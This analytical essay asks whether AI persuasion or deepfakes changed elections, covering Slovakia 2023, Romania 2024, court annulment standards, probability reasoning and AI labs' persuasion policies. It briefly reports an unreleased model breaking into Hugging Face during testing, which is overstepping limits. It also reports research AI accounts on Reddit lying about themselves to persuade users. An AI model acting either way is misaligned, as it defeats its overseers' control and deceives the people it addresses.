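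The probability that the chatbots decided the race depends heavily on the margin. It would be 16% if A had won by 5,000 votes and 69% if A had won by 500.

The probability that AI reversed a result also depends on how precise the evidence is, and less precise evidence can raise it. If the experiments had been smaller and the standard error were 6,000 instead of 3,000, the chance of reversing the 10,000-vote margin would rise from 0.4% to 9%, with no new evidence that the chatbots were more persuasive. A quoted probability of 9% therefore means little without the estimate and its standard error.

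The 0.4% also covers only chance variation in the experiments. The number of people reached, the discount and the share lasting to polling day are often guesses, and errors in guesses multiply. Suppose the best guess is still a shift of 2,000 votes, but each of four factors has about a two-thirds chance of lying between half and double its guessed value. The chance that the shift exceeded 10,000 votes is then about 12%. It is so much higher because four factors that are each only 50% above their guesses multiply to a fivefold difference.

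I wouldn't trust either figure to within a few points, and the gap between them is a reason to state which errors a probability includes. A campaign with good delivery records and a randomised test of its own chatbot could justify something like the first calculation. An outside observer who has only a count of posts could justify the second at best.

AI could have changed the outcome of some race even if it is unlikely to have changed any given one. If a hundred separate races each had a 0.4% chance of reversal, there would be about a one in three chance that AI had changed at least one of them, but the calculation would give no reason to name any particular race.

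### Effects outside the formula

The formula counts people who received a message and changed their own vote, so it misses anyone they persuaded in turn. In Rwanda, counting only villages with radio reception would have captured about a quarter of the effect on militias that Yanagizawa-Drott estimated. Opinions about tax or housing probably spread less readily than mob violence, but voters can still repeat a chatbot's argument to others. If each person a chatbot persuades goes on to persuade 0.2 others on average, and those people do the same, the total rises by a quarter.

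The calculation also misses agenda-setting. A chatbot that keeps bringing up crime may not change what anyone thinks about crime, but voters who now care more about it may choose a different candidate. Survey questions about crime policy would not detect this effect. Asking about vote choice could, but only if the survey compares people who used the chatbot with people who did not. If the whole country starts talking about crime, both groups hear about it, and the comparison misses the effect.

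AI content can also affect political outcomes by influencing politicians rather than voters. A bill that would pass a legislature by 51 votes to 49 fails if two supporters change sides, and an operation might achieve that by flooding their offices with convincing letters from invented constituents. The formula still applies in principle, with 100 legislators in place of a million voters, but an average effect from a survey of the public is almost no help in predicting how a particular senator will respond. Candidates may react to AI content by changing their position, or by spending a week denying a fake recording instead of campaigning.

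Some AI messages can affect votes without trying to persuade anyone. A chatbot might give the wrong registration deadline, or an appeal for donations might raise money for ads that persuade people later. An analyst can include both in the calculation if somebody has recorded them, but wrong answers in private chats are unlikely to have been recorded.

Some of the omitted factors work against the campaign that uses AI. It can lose votes if people find out, and a company caught slanting its assistant would probably lose users as well. Nobody has measured how large that backlash would be in an election.

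Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, thinks AI is unlikely to shape election results much in the near future and worries more about a steady erosion of trust in institutions. A calculation of votes moved does not measure that harm. If half the electorate came to believe that every recording was fake and every count rigged, the margin would stay the same as long as both candidates lost the same number of votes.

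## Claims about single elections: Slovakia 2023 and Romania 2024

Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023 is the one people most often say AI decided. Two days before the vote, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia (PS), seemed to discuss election fraud with Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper *Denník N*. The conversation never took place, and the voices were synthetic. Šimečka's main rival was Robert Fico, a former prime minister who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Fico's party, Smer, won 22.9% of the vote against 18.0% for PS, a lead of about 148,000 votes.

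Journalists soon linked the recording to the result. *The Times* asked in a headline whether this was the first election "swung by deepfakes". The Dial said in the subtitle of *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) that the fake had swung the election.

### The polls before and after the recording

The polls did much to make the claim seem plausible. The last surveys before the vote had Smer and PS almost level, and exit polls on election night put PS ahead, so viewers expected Šimečka to win. By morning, the count showed a clear victory for Fico.

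The exit polls are poor evidence of a late swing, though. They survey people who have just voted, so anyone the recording had won over would already have reported a vote for Fico. A gap between an exit poll and the count mostly reflects who agreed to answer. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024), the main study to question the claim, notes that distrustful Fico supporters were often unwilling to cooperate with pollsters. The director of Focus, one of the polling companies, later admitted that the company had made a mistake.

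The earlier polls are a fairer comparison because pollsters finished them before the recording appeared. If the recording had moved many voters to Fico, Smer would have done better than those polls suggested, and it did, with a margin about 5 points better. But polls have missed by similar amounts in American elections with no such recording, and the reluctance to talk to pollsters that affected those polls would have affected the Slovak ones too.

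### Who heard it

The International Press Institute (IPI) described the fake as a still picture of the two speakers over poor-quality sound that did not seem authentic, with subtitles to make the words clear. Šimečka and Tódová immediately denied that it was real, and fact-checkers backed them up. But Slovak law bars the media from discussing the election in the last two days of a campaign, so the denials got less coverage than they would have a week earlier.

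*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reports that the recording spread through social networks and chain emails and that tens of thousands of people heard it. Štefan Harabin, a former president of the Supreme Court who had been Fico's justice minister, posted a link for his more than 10,000 Telegram followers. Other politicians also shared it. Fico did not comment on it.

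The recording's reported audience was small compared with Smer's winning margin of 148,000 votes. For the recording to have produced that margin, about 74,000 people would have had to switch from PS to Smer. If 100,000 people heard it, the most that "tens of thousands" allows, about three in four of them would have had to be PS supporters who changed sides in two days. The true audience may have been larger, because nobody can count forwarded emails or private messages. But even if a million people heard it, a third of everyone who voted, more than a third of the PS supporters among them would have had to switch.

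The listeners probably included fewer PS supporters than that assumes, because the recording seems to have circulated widely on pro-Fico Telegram channels. Followers of those channels were likely already planning to vote for Fico, if they voted at all.

The remaining possibility is that the fake changed turnout. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, a paper from early 2024, argues that it played a key role by bringing disenchanted voters out for Fico. This is more plausible than conversion, because a story about a rigged election might well anger people who had planned to stay at home. But the paper describes its analysis as speculative for lack of data. To change the result, the fake would also have had to mobilise about 148,000 people, twice as many as it would have had to convert.

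### Why Fico might have won anyway

De Nadal and Jančárik attribute the election result to long-standing conditions. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010. Almost four in five Slovaks saw Russia as their traditional Slavic brother, sympathy for Ukraine had weakened, and only 18% trusted the government. A candidate with Fico's message would have found an audience without any deepfake.

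This explains well why Fico was a strong contender, but it does less to rule out a late effect. Voters had held these attitudes for months or years, so the polls should already have reflected them. The same conditions also made the fake easier to believe. More than half of Slovaks already accepted stories about election manipulation, and De Nadal and Jančárik write that it is hard to imagine more fertile ground. They conclude that calling the recording decisive ignores most of what happened, not that it had no effect.

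The recording would have needed to move far fewer votes to change the government than to change which party came first, provided it moved them to the nationalist Slovak National Party (SNS). Fico governs through a coalition of Smer, the centre-left party Hlas and SNS, which together won 79 of the 150 seats. SNS won 5.6% of the vote, just above the 5% a party needs to enter parliament. With about 19,000 fewer votes, it would have won no seats, and Smer and Hlas would have had about 73 between them, three short of a majority. There is no evidence that the recording moved votes to SNS, and Fico could have looked for another partner if SNS had missed the threshold.

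A survey could have asked Slovaks whether they had heard the recording before they voted, whether they believed it, and when they chose a party. De Nadal and Jančárik give no such figures. Even that survey would have relied on memory, and many people first heard the recording in news coverage after the election. Ideally, interviewers would have questioned the same people just before 28 September and again after the vote.

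Official inquiries have not shown whether the recording changed the result. The Interior Ministry's Centre for Combating Hybrid Threats said it had a significant impact on the credibility of the elections, which is a judgement about trust rather than the result. According to CEDMO's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia*, a prosecutor disagreed with the police's first conclusion and ordered a new investigation, and the police later opened a third. Investigators might eventually establish who made or spread the recording, but that would not show how many votes it changed.

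### Romania's first round

The surprise was much larger in Romania. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an independent with pro-Putin and anti-NATO views, came first in the presidential election with 22.94%, more than 2 million votes. He had received almost no mainstream media coverage and had taken part in no televised debates. Exit polls had put the Social Democrat Marcel Ciolacu first, but he finished third, 2,740 votes behind the centre-right candidate Elena Lasconi, who qualified with Georgescu for a runoff on 8 December.

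On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified several intelligence notes about the election campaign. According to the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), polls had Georgescu below 1% at the start of November, at 6.2% in the middle of the month and at 10.6% on 20 and 21 November. The agency attributed this rise to a coordinated campaign, mainly on TikTok.

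The agencies described several methods, but only platform ranking clearly involved AI.

| Method | What the agencies reported | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Paid influencers | More than 100 people with about 8 million active followers, paid through an online marketplace | None reported |
| Coordinated accounts | About 25,000 TikTok accounts, with instructions sent out on Telegram | None reported |
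| Undeclared money | $381,000 from one TikTok user to accounts promoting Georgescu, who had declared a budget of zero | None reported |
| Platform ranking | Posts without campaign labels, which TikTok treated as entertainment and showed widely | TikTok's recommendation algorithm decided who saw the posts |

The influencers in the campaign described the ideal president under neutral-sounding hashtags, and other accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. Most of the influencers did not know whom they were promoting, according to the Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note*. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate in the race, had paid for the campaign. If so, the payments are weak evidence of a foreign plan to elect Georgescu.

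### How much of it was AI?

Recommendation algorithms are a form of AI, so in a broad sense AI did affect the campaign. But TikTok's algorithm ranked videos that people had made, as it does every day. When most people say that AI swung an election, they mean that a chatbot persuaded voters or a synthetic recording deceived them, which is very different.

Neither the domestic intelligence service nor the Interior Ministry mentioned AI-made content in these notes. The Romanian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024) listed deepfakes, rapid content production and propaganda tailored to individuals as general Russian methods, but included no example from Georgescu's campaign. Mihai Weber, head of the parliamentary committee that oversees the foreign service, later spoke of attempts to influence "the public agenda through the use of artificial intelligence"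 (Dumitrescu, *Russia launched cyberattacks against Romania trying to influence electoral process*). It is unclear from the public documents what he meant.

Even bots seem to have played a smaller role than the figure of 25,000 accounts suggests. The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) reports TikTok's view that there were no bot farms on the platform and that the accounts were basically coordinated volunteers. The agency stressed that each account had its own internet address, which it took as a sign that the organisers were hiding a network. But 25,000 separate supporters would also have had separate addresses, so this evidence fits both explanations equally well.

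TikTok did report deception, though. According to InfoRadar (2025), a Defence Ministry publication, it removed six covert networks between September and December that had targeted Romanians. Their fake accounts supported several presidential candidates, Georgescu in particular. The largest network had more than 27,000 accounts, and TikTok removed it only in December, after the first round.

### Did the campaign change the vote?

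RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reported that the documents helped explain how Georgescu's support had risen "artificially" from 1% to 22%. This credits the whole rise to the campaign, but the documents show only that the two happened together. Georgescu's popularity was also real, as the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis* points out, and seems to have come largely from widespread frustration. A candidate whose support is growing for other reasons will also gain followers, hashtags and views.

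The timing further weakens the claim. The Interior Ministry found that views surged to hundreds of millions after 25 November, and it identified no artificial amplification on TikTok up to polling day. Many of those views must have come from people looking up the unknown candidate who had just won. The Telegram channel that sent out instructions had 1,088 subscribers on election day and 5,005 a week later. The later totals overstate the campaign's reach before the vote because they include people it reached only afterwards.

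Still, the campaign may well have mattered more than the Slovak recording did. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of third place. If the campaign's extra votes came from people who would otherwise have stayed home or backed a minor candidate, it needed to supply about one in six of Georgescu's votes to put him in the runoff. That would be a large effect for advertising in a contest between two famous candidates, but this was a crowded first round in which most voters had barely heard of Georgescu. It was closer to the American primaries where Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact did change votes.

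TikTok has data on which users saw the videos before polling day, how often, and roughly where they were. Researchers could narrow down the campaign's effect by comparing that data with local results, or with a panel of voters willing to share their accounts, as Eady and colleagues did for Russian posts on Twitter. Without such a study, a reasonable person could believe either that the campaign put Georgescu in the runoff or that it added only a few points to a surge already under way.

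### Two rulings in four days

The Constitutional Court dealt with the first round twice. After a losing candidate complained, it ordered a recount, and on 2 December it confirmed the result. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) explains that the judges found no fraud when they applied Article 52 of the presidential election law, which lets the court annul an election if fraud has affected the ranking of candidates for the runoff.

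On 6 December, two days after the declassification, the court annulled the whole election on its own initiative, when Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the runoff. This time the judges relied on a broader constitutional power to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure. The Constitutional Court of Romania's ruling, *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024), bases the annulment on breaches of the rules. Supporters had promoted one candidate without the labels that election law requires and had exploited platform algorithms, and the candidate had reported spending nothing on an obviously expensive campaign.

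The judges said that this had distorted the will of the voters. They reasoned that misleading promotion had prevented voters from forming a free opinion, and that one candidate's heavy exposure had reduced the others' exposure in direct proportion. But they inferred the distortion from the breach itself, and did not estimate how many votes had changed or find that someone else would otherwise have reached the runoff.

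In the Romanian ruling, the judges cited intelligence notes for the claim that digital technologies and artificial intelligence were used in a "non-transparent" way, but they did not identify any AI-made content. The annulment is therefore not evidence that AI changed the result, although people sometimes cite it that way.

### When may a court cancel an election?

A week after the annulment, the president of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly asked the Venice Commission, the Council's advisory body of constitutional lawyers, when a court may annul an election. The Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) sets out general standards that others can use to judge the Romanian ruling. It does not examine the facts of the case or judge the ruling itself.

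The main criterion is whether irregularities may have affected the outcome, so a court must establish both that significant irregularities took place and that they could have changed who won. Even serious violations are not enough if the result would clearly have been the same.

The Commission sets a high bar, requiring "genuine and objective doubts" about the result, but says it would be too strict to require proof that the result actually changed. National laws differ. Some countries, including Norway and Romania, seem to require that an effect on the result was more likely than not, while others, such as Estonia and Mexico, require only that it was possible.

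The test is easiest to apply to mistakes in the count. In May 2016 Alexander Van der Bellen won Austria's presidential runoff by 30,863 votes. Austria's Constitutional Court then found that officials had broken the rules for handling postal ballots in districts where 77,926 votes were at stake. The judges had no evidence of tampering, but they ordered a new runoff because the affected votes were more than enough to reverse the result. Van der Bellen won again, but an annulment can be correct even if the original winner really had won.

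A breach of campaign rules does not show how many ballots it affected. The Commission accepts this but thinks judges must still be able to act on such breaches, because rules on money and fair access would otherwise lose their force. It asks judges to be especially open about how they reasoned from the breach to the result. A court that acts on its own initiative has to show its evidence and explain why it is convinced that the irregularities may have affected the outcome. It should also let the candidates respond.

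The Commission finds it hard to see how what candidates say online could justify an annulment, because political messages are normally free speech, even when opponents call them disinformation. It treats hidden funding differently because the usual rules on spending and transparency also apply online. But doing well on social media does not in itself break a rule, and judges have to determine whether support from other people was really part of the campaign.

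### Why intelligence reports are not enough

The Commission also says that a court must not rely solely on classified intelligence, which may serve only as context. Nobody outside the government can check secret evidence, and a candidate cannot answer it. Voters whose ballots were annulled would have to trust agencies that answer to the people in power.

President Iohannis had declassified the Romanian notes, so strictly speaking the court did not rely on secret documents. But declassification only let the public read the agencies' conclusions, without the means to test them. For example, the notes give the number of accounts but don't list them or explain how they were identified. The domestic intelligence service also admitted that it had no clear data on how the cyberattacks affected the electoral process. The judges cited no other evidence about the campaign, so most of the Commission's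 objection still applies.

The Romanian judges also didn't explain why the breaches probably affected the ranking. Polls had put Georgescu in single figures a week before the vote, so the judges could have argued that hidden promotion probably supplied the 350,000 votes that separated him from third place. That argument would have been open to the objections above, but people could have examined it.

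Legal scholars have taken both sides on the annulment. *The Annulment of the 2024 Romanian Presidential Election* (2025) describes the ruling as a militant defence of democracy that fits European standards for exceptional cases, but also sets out the case that the judges overreached. Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights that he had no chance to refute the accusations. In *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), the court declared the complaint inadmissible, mainly because the Convention's right to free elections covers legislatures and Romania's president is not part of one. It did not consider whether the evidence justified the annulment.

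### The rerun and the prosecutions

Romania held the election again in May 2025 without Georgescu, whom the authorities had barred from standing. George Simion, a far-right ally of Georgescu, won 41% in the first round, more than the roughly 37% the two had won between them in November 2024. Because this result came after months of scrutiny of TikTok, it supports the view that much of Georgescu's vote had been real, though not conclusively, since anger at the annulment may have led some voters to support Simion. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won the runoff by about 830,000 votes.

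AI-made content is easier to find in the rerun than in the election the court cancelled. InfoRadar (2025) reported that a TikTok account used deepfakes to discredit one candidate, and that the Interior Ministry had identified and removed more than 160 accounts. After the vote, a doctored Euronews story about French interference circulated online, according to Romania Insider's *Romania points to "Russian hallmarks" on still ongoing disinformation attack*. The Constitutional Court rejected Simion's request to annul the runoff over alleged foreign interference.

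Prosecutors have since brought serious charges against Georgescu, but a conviction would not show why 2 million people voted for him. In August 2026 the High Court cleared the way for the trial of Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others for actions against the constitutional order (Dumitrescu 2026, *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). Prosecutors allege that they planned violent unrest after the annulment. The trial resumed on 28 September (Nistor and Stoian 2026, *Nou termen în dosarul de tentativă de lovitură de stat*). In November prosecutors also sent Georgescu to trial for fraud, alleging that he and an associate had persuaded a businessman to pay €1.1 million for a bank guarantee that was supposed to secure a loan, which never came (Veridica, *Călin Georgescu, trimis în judecată în dosarul de înșelăciune*).

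The investigation of Bogdan Peșchir, the TikTok user behind the $381,000, bears more directly on the election. Prosecutors had him arrested in 2025 on suspicion of corrupting voters. But that offence concerns payments meant to influence people, so a court could convict him without determining how many votes the money bought.

An American case involving actual AI content also did not require proof that voters were affected. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a synthetic version of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who arranged the calls, was tried for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Prosecutors had to prove an attempt to keep people from voting, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

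## How much proof different decisions need

How much proof a claim needs depends on what people will do with it and on what happens if they are wrong. The New Hampshire prosecutors did not need to know how many voters the fake Biden call had kept at home, but a journalist who wanted to write that it had changed the primary would have needed that number.

### Why the cost of a mistake matters

In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid making value judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner noted that we would want far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not faulty. The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the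 term "inductive risk" for the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept any hypothesis. They can report that one is 90% likely and let doctors or officials decide what to do. This is good advice for people who write about AI and elections, because "there is a 12% chance" is a very different claim from "AI did it". But Rudner had already pointed out that anyone who reports a probability has accepted that figure as correct, which is also a judgement based on incomplete evidence. In the invented race with a million voters, the chance that chatbots had reversed the result was 0.4% or 12%, depending on whether the analyst allowed for errors in the guessed numbers.

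Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). In one of her examples, about the toxic pollutant dioxin, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers at different times and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting the borderline cases as tumours raises the risk that regulators will restrict a harmless dose, while leaving them out raises the risk that they will permit a harmful one. Chen and colleagues faced a similar choice when they discounted the video's effect heavily and the chatbot's not at all. Their choice suits someone who is more afraid of missing a danger than of raising a false alarm.

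Douglas later limited this role for values, arguing that they can help people decide how much evidence is enough but cannot replace evidence. Fear of AI may justify inspecting a chatbot on weak evidence, but it does not make the chatbot more likely to have decided an election.

Simple arithmetic turns the costs of error into a standard of proof. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, F the cost of acting on it if it is false, and M the cost of failing to act if it is true. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore better when

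p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm would be 19 times as bad as a missed harm, people should act only when the probability that the harm is real is above 95%. If a missed harm would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a probability of 1% is enough. Nobody can look up how bad each mistake would be, and people will disagree about it, so two reasonable people can reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

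### From 1% to 95%

Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 1% chance that AI content decided a particular election. Then the candidate whom a deepfake had favoured wins unexpectedly. Suppose also that such upsets happen in 80% of the elections that AI decides and, because polls are often wrong, in 40% of the others. The upset is then twice as likely if AI decided the result.

Out of 10,000 such elections, AI decides 100, and 80 of those are upsets, as are 3,960 of the other 9,900. AI therefore decided 80 of the 4,040 upsets, or 2%. An upset doubles the probability that AI decided the election, from 1% to 2%, but the claim that it did is still almost certainly false.

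Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer more quickly. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Evidence that is twice as likely if AI decided the result as if it did not doubles those odds to 2 to 99, or about 2%. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the analyst would need evidence that is 19 × 99 = 1,881 times as likely if AI decided the result.

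Eleven independent pieces of evidence would be enough if each were twice as likely when AI decided the result as when it didn't, because doubling the odds eleven times multiplies them by 2,048. Independent evidence is hard to find, though. After Slovakia's election, people could point to the opinion polls, the exit polls and commentators' surprise, but all three largely reflected the fact that pollsters had underestimated Fico's party, so counting them separately would exaggerate the case.

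The starting probability matters too, and 1% is only an illustration. A sensible one depends on the margin and on how many people the content reached. In the invented race, a margin of 500 votes gave a 69% chance that chatbots had decided the result. Evidence about nine times as likely if that claim is true as if it is false would raise the probability to 95%. That evidence could not include the conversation records, because the analyst had already used them to calculate the 69%.

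### Four decisions

The decisions below require different levels of confidence and depend on different claims. Only the first depends on all five claims set out at the start, from the existence of the content to a net change larger than the margin.

| Decision | What someone has to show | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact that AI decided an election | All five claims, and that the same campaign without AI would have had a different result | Delivery records, a comparison that uses real votes, and a vote calculation that states its errors |
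| Cancelling a result | That the content existed, broke the rules and reached voters, and that it could have moved more votes than the margin | Platform and spending records that the candidates can challenge, set against the margin |
| Auditing or regulating chatbots | That answers are slanted or false, that people use them, and that such answers can change opinions | Repeated test questions, usage data and experiments |
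| Setting a laboratory's safety threshold | That a model can change opinions or behaviour, with a believable route from there to serious harm | Experiments with people before release, and scenarios for misuse |

A newspaper that reports as fact that AI decided an election implies that the winner doesn't deserve the office, and it tells whoever made the content that the method works. It can avoid both harms by printing a weaker claim, for example that a fake recording spread widely two days before the vote. Because waiting for stronger evidence does so little harm, newspapers have no good reason to relax the standard. The estimate for Florida's butterfly ballot shows that researchers can sometimes meet that standard.

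Judges have to either uphold an election result or cancel it, so they cannot settle for a weaker claim. Wrongly cancelling a result throws away valid votes, and wrongly upholding one may leave the loser in power for years. Under the formula, the countries in the Venice Commission's report that require an effect on the result to be more likely than not treat these errors as equally bad. Those that require only a possible effect treat wrongly upholding a result as much worse than wrongly cancelling one.

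A court has only days or weeks, so it cannot wait for a field experiment. But if it knows how many voters the content reached, it can use the margin of victory to calculate how persuasive the content would have had to be to change the result. To make this possible, platforms would have to keep delivery records from the start of a campaign, in a form that the candidates' own experts could check.

An audit needs less proof because it costs little and doesn't restrict anyone's speech. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) shows how one could work without election results. Its standard is the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and then answers the survey again. Any change in their answers is a rough guide to where informed public opinion would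 go.

In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six popular AI models, which were not instructed to persuade. Three-quarters discussed a policy topic and the rest talked about travel. On American political issues, 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10, though some of that must be because people often answer the same question slightly differently the second time. Across the 65 proposals in the study, opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in four earlier deliberative polls. The travel group showed no such pattern. Unlike the deliberation in those polls, the chatbots did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

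Agreement with deliberative polls does not prove that a model is unbiased. A model could match them on average and still push hard on one issue. Also, 34 of the 65 proposals were about chatbots themselves. Hewitt and colleagues warn developers against training models to score well on the test. The test would be most useful as a warning. If an auditor ran it every few months and one model's influence suddenly diverged, that would be reason to investigate, regardless of the election results.

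Restricting what chatbots may say is a more serious step. It affects every user, including those who would have received accurate answers, and governments can abuse the power. Lawmakers should first have evidence that the harm exists and that the rule would reduce it. A rule against lying about polling dates meets this test because the harm is plain and nobody needs to lie about them. A ban on political persuasion by chatbots does not meet it, because chatbots can persuade voters by giving them good reasons, as pamphlets and canvassers do.

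### Where AI companies draw the line

A company deciding whether to release a model has to judge from tests what the model could do. It cannot observe the model's effect on elections, because no voter has used it yet. In 2025 two leading companies changed their rules on persuasion in opposite directions.

In December 2023, the first version of OpenAI's safety rules listed persuasion as one of four risks the company would track and grade from low to critical. By the time OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, its recent models had reached "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under the new rules, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe harm is one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes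 hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not fit these criteria and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as investigating influence operations and restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. OpenAI also left persuasion off its new list of risks that need more research before it can track them. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk and might now see it as an issue for society and regulators.

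OpenAI's reason for taking persuasion off its list concerns the type of harm more than the strength of the evidence. Under its definition, AI swinging an election would not count as a severe harm unless it led to mass casualties or enormous losses. Even conclusive proof that a chatbot had decided a presidential election might therefore not have put persuasion back on the list. It is also debatable whether such a harm is impossible to remedy. Voters can usually remove a bad government at the next election, but not if that government has rigged it.

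Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, did the opposite in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the dangers for which it sets a "critical capability level", a level of ability at which a model without extra safeguards could cause severe harm. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". It must also be reasonable to expect severe harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI.

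Google sets an alert threshold below the critical level, so that tests give a warning before a model reaches it. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. If a model reaches the critical level, Google has to write a safety case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable, and an internal body has to approve it before release. Google recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, arguing that manipulation does damage more slowly than, for example, a cyberattack, and that society can defend itself.

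Because this threshold refers to expected harm, a small chance of a very large harm could be enough to meet it, and Google does not need proof that a model has ever changed an election. The wording does not define "substantially". In the contest with expert persuaders, AI's effect looked substantial straight after the conversation but not five to ten months later.

Google does test the ability with people, in experiments that randomly assign them to a source without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without that instruction (Google DeepMind, 2026). Researchers then measure attitudes and behaviour, and report whether manipulation works separately from how readily the model attempts it. A model that is good at manipulation but rarely tries it is mainly a danger when someone instructs it to manipulate, whereas one that tries it unprompted could affect ordinary users.

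Both companies revised their rules in 2026. In April, Google added a lower tier of warning levels for some other risks, including biological weapons, but not for manipulation. It still calls the manipulation threshold exploratory.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It defines three tiers of ability for hacking, for weapons and for loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and says that monitoring after release may be a better safeguard than tests beforehand. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the AI evaluation group METR based mainly on the EU's code of practice, always assesses manipulation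 and gives every risk it assesses at least one tier beyond what current models can do. METR offers this as an illustration, not as its own recommendation.

Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was replacing its Preparedness Framework because one unreleased model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing and another, Astra, was close to the critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still judged Astra under the existing framework, which does not track persuasion.

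The field evidence gives some support to OpenAI's preference for monitoring, because a company learns only after release how many people a message reaches. But OpenAI can monitor only its own services, and monitoring would be a poor guard if the company itself wanted to influence users improperly.

OpenAI is more cautious about other dangers. It says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. Rudner would have recognised this reasoning, since missing a dangerous model would do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. OpenAI has no threshold for manipulation, so it cannot apply the same caution there.

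### Alarm and precaution

Simon and Altay think that most people already tend to be too alarmed. They cite a survey in eight countries in which 84% of people were worried about AI being used to create fake content. They see this as part of a familiar cycle of panic over new technologies, encouraged by the attention that dramatic warnings attract and by companies, academics and experts with something to gain. People also tend to think that others are more gullible than themselves, so someone sure they would never fall for a deepfake may still expect one to swing an election.

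Simon and Altay argue that alarm draws attention away from older threats, such as laws that keep people from voting and the intimidation of election officials, and that it may also lead to bad policies and reduce people's trust in democracy. Some experimental evidence supports the last two claims. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (2024), found that Americans who read sweeping warnings about disinformation became less satisfied with democracy and more willing to support strict limits on speech.

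In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) concludes that AI now beats professional persuaders in narrow experiments, and that those experiments may still understate what models can do. One reason, as Linch rightly notes, is that real manipulators will not follow a university's ethics rules. In one study, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts lied about themselves, and one posed as a rape victim. They persuaded more people than 98% of the forum's human users did, while paid raters had put arguments by the same type of model at about the 78th percentile. The two figures measure different things, so the gap does not show that lying made the accounts more persuasive.

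Even so, Linch guesses that current AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in general, because its visible effects in the world are much weaker than the experiments suggest. Linch and the sceptics roughly agree on this, and differ more over how much reassurance to take from weak effects so far. Linzer and Harper (2025) warn in *Countdown to the Midterms* that the lack of a catastrophe in 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability".

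The best argument for governments acting before there is field proof is that proof may never come, even if the effect is real. A study of chatbot users in the 2026 election would have needed about 50,000 people to detect a one-point shift, and no such study exists. Capabilities may also improve faster than researchers can measure them, since newer models have often replaced the ones tested by the time an experiment is published.

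But the same argument would justify precautions against anything too small to detect, so on its own it cannot support burdensome measures. It does support light ones that also produce evidence. Auditing chatbots, keeping delivery records and recruiting panels of voters before a campaign would be worth doing even if Simon and Altay are entirely right, because the results would help to show that they are. Restrictions on speech are harder to justify this way, because if they rest on a mistake, they harm people in the meantime and may prevent researchers from discovering it.

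### Harm that needs no changed result

AI can harm voters without changing who wins. A person who misses an election because of a lie about the date loses their vote, even if their candidate wins. For this kind of harm, the relevant claims are that the content existed and reached people.

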